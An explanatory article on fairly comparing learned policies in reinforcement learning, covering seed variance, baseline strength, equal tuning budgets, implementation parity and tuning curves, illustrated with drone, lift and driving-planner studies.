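# Fair comparison of learned policies: baselines, budgets, metrics and seeds

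## What is compared when two learned policies are compared

A policy is a rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. A learned policy is produced by training rather than written by a programmer. It can be the controller of a walking robot, a program that plays video games, or a language model that operates a computer. Researchers who propose a new training method usually support it by training some policies with it and some with an older method, running them all on the same tasks, and reporting that the new ones score higher. The strength of this evidence depends on things the scores do not show: how much effort went into the older method, how long the researchers trained the policies on each side, which score they chose, and how many times they repeated the experiment.

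### Agent, environment and return

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a program can learn to act by trial and error. It divides a problem into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which contains everything the agent acts upon. Consider, as an invented example, the control of the lifts in an office building. At every step the agent receives an observation (which buttons people have pressed, where the cars are) and picks an action, such as sending an empty car to the ground floor. The environment then changes and returns a reward, a single number that scores the latest step. Here the reward might be −1 for every passenger who spent the past second waiting. An episode is one complete stretch of interaction, say a working day, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it:

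$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

A return of −90,000 then means that passengers waited a total of 90,000 seconds that day. During training, many algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Papers on Atari video games, a common test bed, still report the unweighted sum. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that the reported score therefore differs from the quantity most of these agents optimise.

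An observation rarely contains the full state of the environment. The lift controller registers that someone pressed the button on the sixth floor, but not whether one person or twelve are waiting there. Atari programs usually receive the last four observations stacked together because one screen image does not show which way a ball is moving.

The same policy also earns a different return each day, because passengers arrive at irregular times and some policies pick their actions partly at random. Researchers normally define a policy's quality as its expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi]$, where $\pi$ is the policy. Expected return is a property of an infinite sample of evaluation runs, as *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes, so researchers estimate it by averaging the returns from a finite number of rollouts. A rollout is one execution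 of the finished policy on the task.

In standard reinforcement learning, the agent acts, at first more or less at random, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns. Imitation learning starts from recorded demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to output the action the demonstrator took after each recorded observation. Offline reinforcement learning also uses a fixed set of recordings, but these include rewards, so the algorithm can try to improve on the people or programs that produced the recordings. In every case, evaluation consists of running the finished policy and adding up the rewards.

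### Why two runs of the same code differ

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training begins, such as the learning rate, the amount of data in each update and the size of the neural network. The training code also draws random numbers, which determine the network's initial weights, the agent's exploratory actions and often the situations in which episodes start. A seed is the number that fixes the sequence of these draws.

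Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, isolated the effect of the seed on a simulated drone learning to hover. They trained it five times with one seed and five times with five different seeds, for 500,000 steps each, and held everything else fixed, including the 20 evaluation episodes. The five runs with a common seed produced policies with identical parameters and a return of 18.43. The runs with different seeds averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7 percent of the mean. Repeating a run with the same seed confirms that the software is deterministic but adds no information about the algorithm. That determinism took some engineering, because in the more common arrangement, where the simulator and the policy exchange messages through separate software, Haridevan and colleagues measured variable delays and found that trajectories with identical starts drifted apart.

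Small random differences can grow because the agent generates its own training data. Suppose a lift controller happens to leave most cars on the ground floor during its first simulated days. It collects plenty of data on the morning rush and little on the evening one. Its next update reflects that imbalance, and the updated policy determines what data it collects next. Another run of the same code may start with its cars at the top and learn a quite different policy.

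In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare agents trained with the same algorithm to laboratory rats of one subspecies, because the agents differ both by birth (their initial weights) and by upbringing (the data each one meets). They trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action with a neural network, on a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. Most agents finished with a return near −450 and a smaller group near −250. The mean, about −425, falls between the two groups and does not describe either accurately.

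### Three questions, three kinds of repetition

Chance affects rollouts, training and the choice of settings, so "which one is better?" can mean several things. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) distinguishes between comparing classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories, and comparing the algorithms that train them. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier at the factory and builds it into the product, so it wants the best classifier. A company that sells an email program that learns to filter each user's junk mail wants the best learning algorithm, because the algorithm will run again on every user's messages. A single excellent filter trained during development is poor evidence that the company has found that algorithm.

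The blood-cell case corresponds to comparing two finished policies. Both policies are fixed, and how they were produced doesn't matter, so an engineer could have written one by hand. Researchers estimate the difference $J(\pi_A) - J(\pi_B)$ by repeating rollouts.

The junk-mail case corresponds to comparing two algorithms at given settings. Write $\pi_{h,s}$ for the policy that an algorithm produces with hyperparameters $h$ and seed $s$. The quantity of interest is now $\mathbb{E}_s[J(\pi_{h,s})]$, the average quality over all the policies that the algorithm might have produced, and the thing to repeat is the training run. More rollouts cannot stand in for more runs. If the researchers train $n$ policies independently and evaluate each with $m$ rollouts, the variance of their overall average is

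$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{roll}}^2}{nm}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the spread of true quality between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{roll}}$ the spread of returns between rollouts of one policy. Raising $m$ shrinks only the second term. If seeds alone spread the returns by 1.27, as in the drone experiment, a study with one run per algorithm keeps that uncertainty after a million rollouts.

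The two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose an old algorithm produces lift controllers with an average wait of 40 seconds on every seed, while a new one produces an average wait of 34 seconds on one seed in three and 49 on the rest, for a mean of 44. A manufacturer that trains ten controllers in a simulator, tests them all and installs the best one everywhere should use the new algorithm, since the chance of at least one good run in ten is about 98 percent. A manufacturer that trains each lift's controller once, on site, should keep the old one. However, training ten controllers and keeping the best is now part of the first manufacturer's procedure, so a fair comparison should allow a rival procedure ten attempts too.

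Papers often treat evidence about one question as an answer to the other. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, give the example of a paper that claims logistic regression performs well on a problem based on a test of one fitted model. They also prove that if an analyst can only run an algorithm and look at the output, no test can reveal much about how it performs on training sets of a given size unless there is enough data for many such sets. Evaluating one fitted model needs only a reasonable amount of held-out data. Their theorem concerns independent data points, and someone with a simulator can often generate fresh experience for every run. But a laboratory that has recorded one set of 200 robot demonstrations faces a similar obstacle. It can establish which cloned policy is better, and it can vary the seed, but it learns little about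 how the algorithms would perform on another 200 demonstrations.

Practitioners who adopt an algorithm rarely receive good hyperparameters with it, so they will also want to know which method does better when the hyperparameter search is included. A method here is an algorithm together with the procedure and ranges used to set its hyperparameters. The search is partly random, because the settings it tries, and which of them get a lucky run, vary between attempts. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) treats the search as a separate source of variance, whether a program or a person carries it out. If $\hat h(\omega)$ is the setting that a search with randomness $\omega$ selects under a fixed tuning budget, the target is $\mathbb{E}_{\omega,s}[J(\pi_{\hat h(\omega),s})]$. Estimating it means repeating the whole tuning procedure.

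Hardly anyone repeats the whole search, because doing so takes too much computation. Repeating a search over 50 settings 20 times, for example, takes 1,000 training runs and yields 20 measurements. The usual practice is to search once, keep the best setting and run only that setting with several seeds. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) calls this "tune-and-report". The resulting error bars leave out the variation between searches, and the score leaves out the computation the search used. Jordan and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an extreme case, in which every parameter of an algorithm's policy is treated as a hyperparameter. Thorough tuning would find the optimal policy, and the algorithm would get a perfect score without learning anything. They propose an alternative that needs less computation. Each algorithm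 must come with a rule for setting its own hyperparameters, if necessary by drawing them at random from a stated range, so that every run counts as a measurement.

That alternative is a stricter test because it measures how well an algorithm works with little or no tuning for the task. It suits someone who must control a real, occupied building and cannot try 50 settings on it. It disadvantages a new idea whose hyperparameters nobody yet understands, and Patterson and colleagues accept that researchers may want to know how well such an algorithm *can* perform, though they warn about the pitfalls of measuring it. The two aims can favour different algorithms. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) plots performance against dependence on tuning, and one region of the plot contains algorithms that improve on a reference score but whose reliance on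 tuning for each environment increases by more than their performance does.

### From a table of scores to a claim

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe the field's standard protocol, in which researchers propose an algorithm, describe it, and show that it beats existing algorithms on benchmark problems. This protocol dominated their survey of papers from a leading 2022 conference. The benchmark problems usually come from a suite, a fixed set of tasks that many groups share. The evidence is a table with a row for each task, a column for each method, and an average return over a few training runs in each cell.

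Such a table can support a claim about particular algorithms at particular settings on particular tasks. Readers generally want a broader claim, and showing a new algorithm winning on a benchmark implies that it will also win elsewhere. Dietterich considered the question of performance on new domains perhaps the most fundamental and difficult in machine learning. Some papers only present one policy that does something no earlier policy could do, and careful rollouts of that policy are enough to demonstrate this. The problem arises when the demonstration is also used as evidence that the training method is superior.

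### One comparison with four faults

Suppose a paper reports that a new lift controller serves 91 percent of passengers within a minute, against 84 percent for an old one. The experiment behind the two figures looked like this:

| | New controller | Old controller |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter settings tried | 60 | 1 (defaults chosen for another building) |
| Training steps | 20 million | 5 million |
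| Trained to improve | Share served within a minute | Average waiting time |
| Training runs | 3 | 3 |
| Share served within a minute, by run | 89, 91, 93% | 80, 84, 88% |

No one tuned the old controller's hyperparameters for this building, so some or all of the seven points may come from tuning. Patterson and colleagues show that this effect can be large. On a simulated lunar landing task, DQN with default hyperparameters from another environment looked far worse than a simple algorithm that they treated as the new proposal, but DQN improved greatly when they retuned it. The old lift controller also had only a quarter as much training as the new one and may still have been improving when training stopped.

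The score favours one side. Because a passenger who has waited 61 seconds already counts as a failure, a controller can raise its share by leaving that passenger waiting and sending the car to someone who has just pressed a button. A controller trained to cut average waiting time has no such incentive, and might well achieve the lower average.

Then there are the three runs. A 95 percent confidence interval for a mean, if the results are roughly normally distributed, is

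$$\bar M \pm t\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\bar M$ is the average of the $n$ runs and $\hat\sigma$ their standard deviation. The multiplier $t$ is close to 1.96 for a large number of runs but 4.303 for three. The interval for the new controller therefore stretches from 86 to 96 percent, and the one for the old controller from 74 to 94. Overlapping intervals do not prove that the two are equal, but these leave room for a difference much larger than seven points and for none at all.

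More runs would fix only this last fault. With a hundred seeds for each policy, the intervals would be narrow, but the comparison would still measure the advantage of a controller that was tuned, trained for longer and scored on a metric that favors it. These faults can arise without bad faith, because people who have spent months on an algorithm know how to make it work and which tasks suit it, and they rarely know rival algorithms as well.

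Researchers have criticized this kind of evidence for about a decade. Henderson and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) documented how much implementation details and seeds can change results, and observed that few papers tested whether their reported differences were significant. Later work, including the handbook by Patterson and colleagues, proposed better procedures. Castro argued in 2025 that the field should stop focusing only on performance and study why its algorithms behave as they do. Omi, Bae and colleagues' *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that proper tuning often changes the ranking of algorithms. For language models trained by reinforcement learning, *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the standard deviation between seeds at about five percentage points. With that much variation, confirming a two-point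 gain, a common size for a published improvement, would take about 99 training runs for each method compared.

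## Choosing baselines and making them strong

A baseline is like the control group in a drug trial, which gets the same care as the treated patients except for the drug, so doctors can credit the drug with any difference in recovery. Similarly, a difference in performance between two policies measures the effect of a new idea only if the baseline shares everything else with the new policy, including the tasks, the information and the effort spent on tuning. The baseline also has to suit the claim, so a paper with several claims may need several baselines.

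### Which baseline tests which claim

The simplest baseline is a policy with no skill, such as one that stands still, repeats a fixed cycle or acts at random. It tests whether a high score requires the behaviour the task's designers intended. Humanoid, a benchmark in which a simulated human figure should learn to run, gives 5 points for every step that the figure stays upright. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a figure that stands still earns nearly 5,000 points. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, point out that two earlier papers had measured learning speed by the time needed to reach 2,500 and 5,280 points. Standing still is enough to pass the lower threshold and come close to the higher one. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000 points instead.

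Comparing a learned policy with a hand-designed controller tests whether learning was worth the effort. Engineers write the controller from their knowledge of the system, and it is usually what they would install without a learned policy. Beating only other learned policies doesn't show that learning was worthwhile.

Comparing a new method with a simple learned one tests whether the new method's elaborate parts are necessary. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from nuPlan, a driving benchmark based on 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. One nuPlan score measures how closely a planner predicts the path the human driver took over the next eight seconds. A small network given only the car's own recent motion and the centre line of its route scored 86 out of 100. Two published networks given much richer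 descriptions of the scene scored 82 and 83, and none of the earlier studies had tried the centre line alone. The most closely matched control of this kind is the new method without its new component.

Finally, claiming that a method is the best requires comparing it with the strongest known method of any kind. In driving, that has often been a set of hand-written rules, or a network with rules that correct its output. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which proposes a way to improve a learned driving planner, leaves planners that rely heavily on such corrections out of its comparison because their scores reflect both the network and the rules. This is reasonable for a claim about what a network has learned, but the resulting table cannot show which planner drives best.

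### Three advantages for the learned controller

A classical controller takes careful work to become a strong baseline, and researchers who specialise in learning may not know how to do it. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences for quadrotors (drones with four rotors) that must follow a looping curve through the air while turning to a prescribed heading.

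The learned controller is a neural network trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for 200 million simulated steps. The classical one is a geometric controller, which computes its commands from a formula. It starts with the acceleration that the drone should have:

$$a = -K_p(p - p_d) - K_v(v - v_d) + a_g + \ddot p_d$$

Here $p$ and $v$ are the drone's position and velocity, $p_d$ and $v_d$ are those of the moving target, and $a_g$ offsets gravity. The gains $K_p$ and $K_v$ set how strongly the controller corrects errors in position and velocity. The last term, $\ddot p_d$, is the target's acceleration. Control engineers call this feedforward, and without it the drone turns only after it starts to drift off the curve. A second loop then tilts the drone to produce the desired acceleration. The whole controller has eight gains to tune,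 whereas the network has about 276,000 parameters.

Kunapuli and colleagues identify three asymmetries that can favour the learned controller: its objective, its training data and its information about the path ahead. Among the earlier papers they surveyed, four compared a learned controller with a geometric one. In all four, the learned controller was optimised for a stated objective and the geometric one was not. In three of them, neither controller was trained or tuned on moving trajectories or given full feedforward information. The fourth, on a controller called DATT, gave the learned controller all three advantages.

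To repair the asymmetry in the objective, Kunapuli and colleagues tuned the eight gains with an automatic search on the same reward that the network maximised. Apart from a factor for the length of a time step, this reward is

$$r = 15\,e^{-d/\delta} - 4\,|\Delta\psi| - 0.05\,\|\Delta v\| - 0.01\,\|\Delta\omega\|$$

where $d$ is the distance from the target in metres and the other terms penalise errors in heading, velocity and rotation. The tolerance $\delta$ shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1 during training. At 0.1, an error of ten centimetres cuts the first term from 15 to about 5.5. An engineer who adjusts gains by hand until the flight looks steady has no particular reason to remove those ten centimetres, while the network's training pushes hard in that direction.

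Tuning the geometric controller on the same family of curves and range of starting positions used to train the network removes the difference in task data. Engineers often tune a real drone while it hovers, because a crash is expensive, and then keep those gains for every flight. Both controllers also receive the next ten target points on the path. The network takes them as extra inputs, and the geometric controller uses the differences between them to estimate the derivatives in its formula.

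Kunapuli and colleagues also undid these repairs separately, on a quadrotor with a rigid arm whose tip had to follow the curve. With all the repairs in place, the geometric controller earned a reward of 13.792 and the learned one 13.621. With hand-tuned gains, the geometric controller earned only 13.494, so changing the tuning procedure was enough to reverse the ranking. Gains tuned for hovering lowered its reward less, to 13.695. Removing information about the path had the largest effect, and even the learned controller fell to 11.559 without it. Some earlier studies had replaced the geometric controller's feedforward terms with an integral term, which corrects errors that build up over time. This did worse than just leaving the feedforward terms out.

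The main comparison ran each repaired controller 1,000 times:

| | Learned | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor: reward (maximum 15) | 14.196 | 13.447 |
| Quadrotor: position error (m) | 0.119 | 0.158 |
| Quadrotor: heading error (rad) | 0.274 | 0.483 |
| With arm: reward (maximum 15) | 13.621 | 13.792 |
| With arm: position error (m) | 0.118 | 0.136 |
| With arm: heading error (rad) | 0.487 | 0.405 |

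Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that "GC outperforms RL on the reward objective", but the geometric controller (GC) did so only with the arm attached. On the plain quadrotor, the learned controller won on all three measures, and by a wider margin. Given the reported spread between trials, the gap in reward is about 14 standard errors on the plain quadrotor and three with the arm, so neither gap is likely to be due to luck in the rollouts. However, the trials are all rollouts of finished controllers, so they do not show how much a second training run would have changed the network.

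The learned controller recovers faster from a bad starting position but settles slightly off the target. The geometric controller recovers more slowly, but its error shrinks to zero. The comparison therefore favours the learned controller if episodes are short and the geometric one if they are long.

Catching a ball depends almost entirely on how quickly the controller can move the drone. In this test, the drone with the arm had to reach the spot where a thrown ball would come down. With 0.79 seconds to get there, the learned controller caught 65 percent of the balls and the geometric one 30 percent. With 1.09 seconds, the learned controller caught every ball and the geometric one 37 percent, and with 1.99 seconds they caught 99 and 97 percent. The geometric controller observes the drone's centre of mass, while the learned one observed the tip of the arm, which could have contributed to the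 gap. Kunapuli and colleagues therefore trained another network that observed only the centre of mass. It caught 75 percent at 1.09 seconds, so the choice of observation explains only part of the gap. They suspect that the geometric controller's structure, with one loop feeding another, limits its agility.

Errors in the simulator also change which controller scores higher. A network trained with idealised motors earned a reward of only 2.941 when the simulation included motor delays and limits, while a geometric controller tuned with idealised motors still earned 12.709. After training on the realistic motors, the network led by 13.053 to 12.595. These experiments were all in simulation, so they don't establish which controller would do better on a physical drone.

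### Advantages for the hand-designed controller

Unfairness can also run the other way. Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, compared learned and classical controllers for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline at a set distance. One of the classical methods, feedback linearisation, computes the required force as

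$$\tau = Ma + C(\nu)\nu + D(\nu) + g(\eta)$$

where $a$ is the acceleration the controller wants, $M$ is the mass (including an allowance for the water that moves with the vehicle), and the other terms are the forces from rotation, drag, and weight and buoyancy. The simulator moves the vehicle with exactly the same $M$, $C$, $D$ and $g$. The unwanted forces therefore cancel, and the vehicle accelerates by exactly $a$ as long as the thrusters can supply the force. Engineers working with a real vehicle would have only estimates of these quantities.

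Even with this help, feedback linearisation kept the set distance less accurately than the policies trained with PPO and with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, PPO's predecessor). All three completed the route in all 30 test episodes, but feedback linearisation had a distance error of 0.231 metres, against 0.146 for PPO and 0.142 for TRPO. Chin and colleagues write that it "matches or exceeds the tracking accuracy of PPO and TRPO", but its error in their own table is about 60 percent larger. A standard PID controller, which corrects errors without any model of the vehicle, had an error of 0.215 metres, slightly smaller than that of feedback linearisation.

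The privileged model given to feedback linearisation may have hidden a disadvantage in its tuning. Chin and colleagues explain that a designer can choose its gains directly from a desired speed and smoothness of response, whereas PPO and TRPO each trained for 20 million steps on the task's reward. A fairer comparison would tune the gains on that reward and give the controller a model with realistic errors. The study also has only one run per controller, on one L-shaped route of about ten metres, which is weak evidence for ranking controllers with similar errors.

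*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case of a baseline with privileged information, in the driving simulator CARLA. The paper's learned planner scored 64, and the rule-based planner PDM-Lite scored 73. But PDM-Lite reads the type and parameters of each upcoming hazard from the simulator, which no existing perception system provides, and it applies special rules to some hazards. The paper discloses this, so readers can treat the 73 as a reference point rather than as the score of a competing planner that could be used in a real car.

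### Random search against deep reinforcement learning

Some of the most instructive baselines have been simple methods that did far better than specialists expected. Examples include carefully tuned baselines in offline reinforcement learning, routing heuristics, and simulated annealing for chip layout. Another is random search on simulated walking robots, which researchers in 2018 usually controlled with neural networks trained by increasingly complicated algorithms.

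Mania and colleagues replaced the network with a single matrix $M$, which multiplies the observation to give the action. Their algorithm draws random matrices $\delta_k$ of the same size, adds each one to $M$ and subtracts it from $M$ in small amounts, runs both versions, and moves $M$ in the directions that earned more:

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left[r(M+\nu\delta_k) - r(M-\nu\delta_k)\right]\delta_k$$

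Here $r$ is the return from one episode, $\nu$ is the size of the disturbance and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The sum covers the $b$ most promising directions. Dividing by $\sigma_R$, the standard deviation of their returns, keeps the steps from growing as returns become more variable. The version that solved Humanoid also rescales each part of the observation to a common range.

The best policy for Humanoid earned 11,600, more than any result that Mania and colleagues had found in the literature. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the method reached a standard threshold in about 2,000 episodes, compared with 10,000 for TRPO. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, however, it scored 5,024 after ten million steps, compared with about 11,500 for a newer algorithm called soft actor-critic. Over 100 seeds, it trained successful policies about 70 percent of the time on five of the six robots and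 20 percent of the time on the sixth.

Mania and colleagues chose their method's hyperparameters on the same three seeds they used to compare it with other methods, and they estimated many of the other methods' scores from graphs in other papers. They also removed the bonus for staying upright during training, because with it their policies got stuck standing still. These choices make the claims about learning speed uncertain, but they don't affect the finding that a linear policy can make the humanoid run. Success on Humanoid is therefore poor evidence that a task needs a deep network.

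Mania and colleagues tested random search on a small linear system for which control theory gives the optimal controller once the dynamics are known. Random search needed orders of magnitude more samples than an even older method, which estimates the dynamics from data and computes the controller from that estimate.

*Exploration in Action Space* (2020) later proposed an explanation for the result on walking robots. Most reinforcement learning algorithms explore by varying the action at every step, so the number of random choices grows with the length of the episode. In the paper's example, varying the actions means searching 6,000 dimensions, while random search over the policy's parameters searches only 17. If this explanation is right, random search should lose its advantage for large networks and short episodes, and it is a strong baseline mainly for long tasks that a small policy can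 solve.

### Rules against learned drivers

In nuPlan's main driving test, a planner controls a car in simulated traffic for 15 seconds at a time and receives a score from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort, safety and obedience to traffic rules. Dauner and colleagues tried the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old for following the car in front:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

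The car accelerates at rate $a$ on an empty road, accelerates less as its speed $v$ approaches the target $v_0$, and brakes when the gap $s$ falls below the safe distance $s^*$. Combined with a search for the right lanes, this formula beat every learned planner in the study. This had gone unnoticed because most research on learned planners at the time compared them only with one another.

Dauner and colleagues then built a stronger version, PDM-Closed. It generates 15 candidate paths from five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulates each for four seconds, and follows the one with the best score. It brakes hard if that path would lead to a collision within two seconds. A hybrid of PDM-Closed and a learned component won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other entries. Part of this strength is specific to the benchmark, because PDM-Closed's scoring function closely resembles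 nuPlan's metric. Planners trained to imitate human drivers had no such direct link to the metric. The quadrotor study had a similar difference in objectives, but there it favored the learned policy.

Learned planners have since caught up on this benchmark. *CarPlanner* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning, beat PDM-Closed by 4.02 points when the other cars replayed recorded movements, but scored slightly lower than PDM-Closed when they reacted to the planner's car. The table below combines the 2023 figures with later ones from Jaeger and colleagues and from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), all on the same 1,118 scenarios.

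| Planner | Type | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN (best learned planner in the 2023 study) | Learned | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 92 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | not reported | 93.8 |
| Mosaic | Both | 95.6 | 94.2 |

GIGAFLOW's lead over PDM-Closed is small, and GIGAFLOW's code is not public. Mosaic compares a proposal from PDM-Closed with one from a partly learned planner at every step and follows the better one. Le Large and colleagues list scores for interPlan, a benchmark of unusual and highly interactive situations. Mosaic scores 54.1 and PDM-Closed scores 41.2, ahead of the best purely learned planner in their table at 37.0.

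The rule-based planner PDM-Closed also benefited from the simulated traffic in nuPlan's reactive test, where the other cars follow IDM, the formula on which PDM-Closed is based. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) replaced these cars with a learned model of human traffic. On a set of hard scenarios, PDM-Closed dropped from 75.2 to 67.3, while Diffusion Planner, a learned method, rose from 68.8 to 75.7. Four of the five learned planners improved. On a random set of scenarios, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, 90.6 to 88.5. Replaying the human driver's recorded path scored 94.3 there, higher than any of the planners.

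### One name, several implementations

Two programs that implement the same algorithm can perform very differently, so a comparison of two algorithms can end up mostly measuring differences in their code. The best-known case is PPO and TRPO, which differ on paper in how they keep each update from changing the policy too much. Researchers had generally credited PPO's better scores to its simpler rule. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the gain to details of the code, such as scaling the rewards, normalising the observations and lowering the learning rate over time.

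The remedy is implementation parity. Researchers run both methods through the same code for the environment, network, preprocessing and evaluation, and change only the part their claim is about. The two methods can still use different settings. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, an older driving policy based on PPO, and got a driving score of 22 with its original settings and 33 with a set of PPO settings from Atari games. When they changed only the learning rate to the Atari value, the score fell to 2.

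Their comparison of reward functions shows the same danger. When each update used 256 samples, Roach's complicated reward scored 34 and their simpler one scored 21. With 1,024 samples, Roach's reward scored 2 and the simpler one scored 38. A paper that reported only the larger size would show the simpler reward winning by 36 points, but the two rewards' best scores differ by only four.

Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper saves the work of running it, but any differences between the two set-ups then affect the comparison. For example, two papers give different scores for Flow Planner, a learned driving planner, on the same nuPlan test in reactive traffic. *G2DP* (2026) lists it at 83.31, while *GRID-Planner* (2026) reran the official code and got 79.90. GRID-Planner's own method scores 82.59, which is 2.69 points above the rerun score but 0.72 below the one in *G2DP*. On the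 hard scenarios, it leads the rerun score by 4.27 points and the *G2DP* score by 0.73.

When a baseline's rerun score differs from its published score, it is hard to say which is right. Rerunning the baseline puts both methods on the same machine and software, which is normally the better practice, but a mistake in the rerun would lower the baseline's score and make the new method look better by comparison. Researchers can guard against this by first reproducing the published score under the original conditions. If they cannot, they should report both scores and look for the cause of the difference.

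### Signs of a weak baseline

Readers can often spot a weak baseline without running any code:

- The baseline scores lower than in its own paper or in other recent papers, and the authors do not mention it. A quick search for the baseline's name on the same benchmark is usually enough to find this.
- The authors took the baseline as it came. Kunapuli and colleagues found drone studies whose classical controller was simply the one in the firmware of a commercial drone. Phrases such as "default parameters" deserve attention when the new method had a search of its own.
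- The inputs differ. A list of what each policy observes, set beside the list for its rival, will reveal a missing map, a missing view of the path ahead or access to the simulator's internal state.
- All the baselines belong to one family, or some of them are nearly the same method. Of the six classical controllers in the underwater study, one is a small network trained to copy another.
- The baseline is famous but no longer the strongest of its kind. PDM-Closed is still the usual rule-based opponent in driving papers, although *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that its rule-based planner RAD significantly outperforms it.
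- The scores come from different versions of a benchmark. Jaeger and colleagues warn that results on their CARLA test, longest6 v2, are not comparable with those on the original longest6, where the traffic drives at a half to a third of the speed.
- The baseline fails in a way that an expert would fix in an afternoon, such as a drone that oscillates around its target or a car that never pulls away from a green light. Videos and plots of single episodes reveal this more readily than tables of averages.

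## Giving every method the same tuning effort

A well-chosen, correctly implemented baseline can still lose because the researchers tried more hyperparameter settings for the new method. The best score in a search tends to rise with the number of settings tried, even when the extra settings are no better than the others.

### Why the best of many tries scores too high

Consider two equally good methods, A and B. Every setting of either method has a true average score of 70, but seeds spread the results of single training runs around it with a standard deviation of 5. Researchers try 50 settings of A and five of B, with one run each. If the results are normally distributed, the best of $n$ has an expected score of

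$$70 + 5c_n$$

where $c_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, is 1.16 for five draws and 2.25 for 50. On average, the paper would report 81.2 for A and 75.8 for B. A would win 91 percent of such comparisons, because each of the 55 runs is equally likely to be the best and 50 of them belong to A.

This error comes from using the same runs to choose a setting and to score it. Retraining the chosen settings with new seeds removes the error, and both methods' scores fall back to 70. But new seeds do not make up for an unequal search, because in practice some settings are better than others and a longer search is more likely to find a good one. In the last two rows of the table, the true averages of the settings vary too, also with a standard deviation of 5.

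| | B: best of 5 settings | A: best of 50 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Settings equally good, score from the search | 75.8 | 81.2 |
| Settings equally good, score with new seeds | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Settings differ, score from the search | 78.2 | 85.9 |
| Settings differ, score with new seeds | 74.1 | 78.0 |

In the last row, A still leads by almost four points. A's chosen setting is better than B's, but B would have gained just as much from trying 45 more settings. A fair comparison needs new seeds and the same number of settings tried for each method.

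### Scores at every tuning budget

A score at one tuning budget is of little use to a reader who has a smaller or larger one. A tuning curve instead plots the expected score of the best setting against the number of settings tried. Dodge and colleagues introduced these curves in language processing in 2019, and Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022) brought them to offline reinforcement learning in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*.

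A single search is enough to draw the whole curve. Sort the scores of the $N$ settings so that $v_1 \le v_2 \le \dots \le v_N$. If someone picks $b$ of the settings at random, with repeats allowed, the chance that none of them beats $v_i$ is $(i/N)^b$. The chance that $v_i$ is the best of the $b$ is therefore the difference between two such terms, and the expected best score is

$$\hat\theta_b = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^b - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^b\right]$$

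With three settings that scored 10, 20 and 60, the expected best is 30 for one try and about 41 for two. A version without repeats gives $v_i$ the weight $\binom{i-1}{b-1}/\binom{N}{b}$ instead, so the curve reaches the top score exactly when $b = N$.

The formula assumes that the search sampled its settings at random, so it does not hold if a person or program chose settings based on earlier results. It also treats each $v_i$ as the setting's true score, so if each score comes from a single run, which may be lucky or unlucky, the curve has the upward bias described above.

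Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the idea to published results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. CQL, PLAS, CRR and BREMEN are offline reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | 1 setting | 3 settings | 8 settings | All settings | Number tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1794 | 2179 | – | 2179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1773 | 2072 | 2391 | 2832 | 30 |
| PLAS | 1475 | 1996 | 2316 | 2507 | 15 |
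| CRR | 1013 | 1477 | 1636 | 1668 | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1318 | 1691 | 1795 | 12 |

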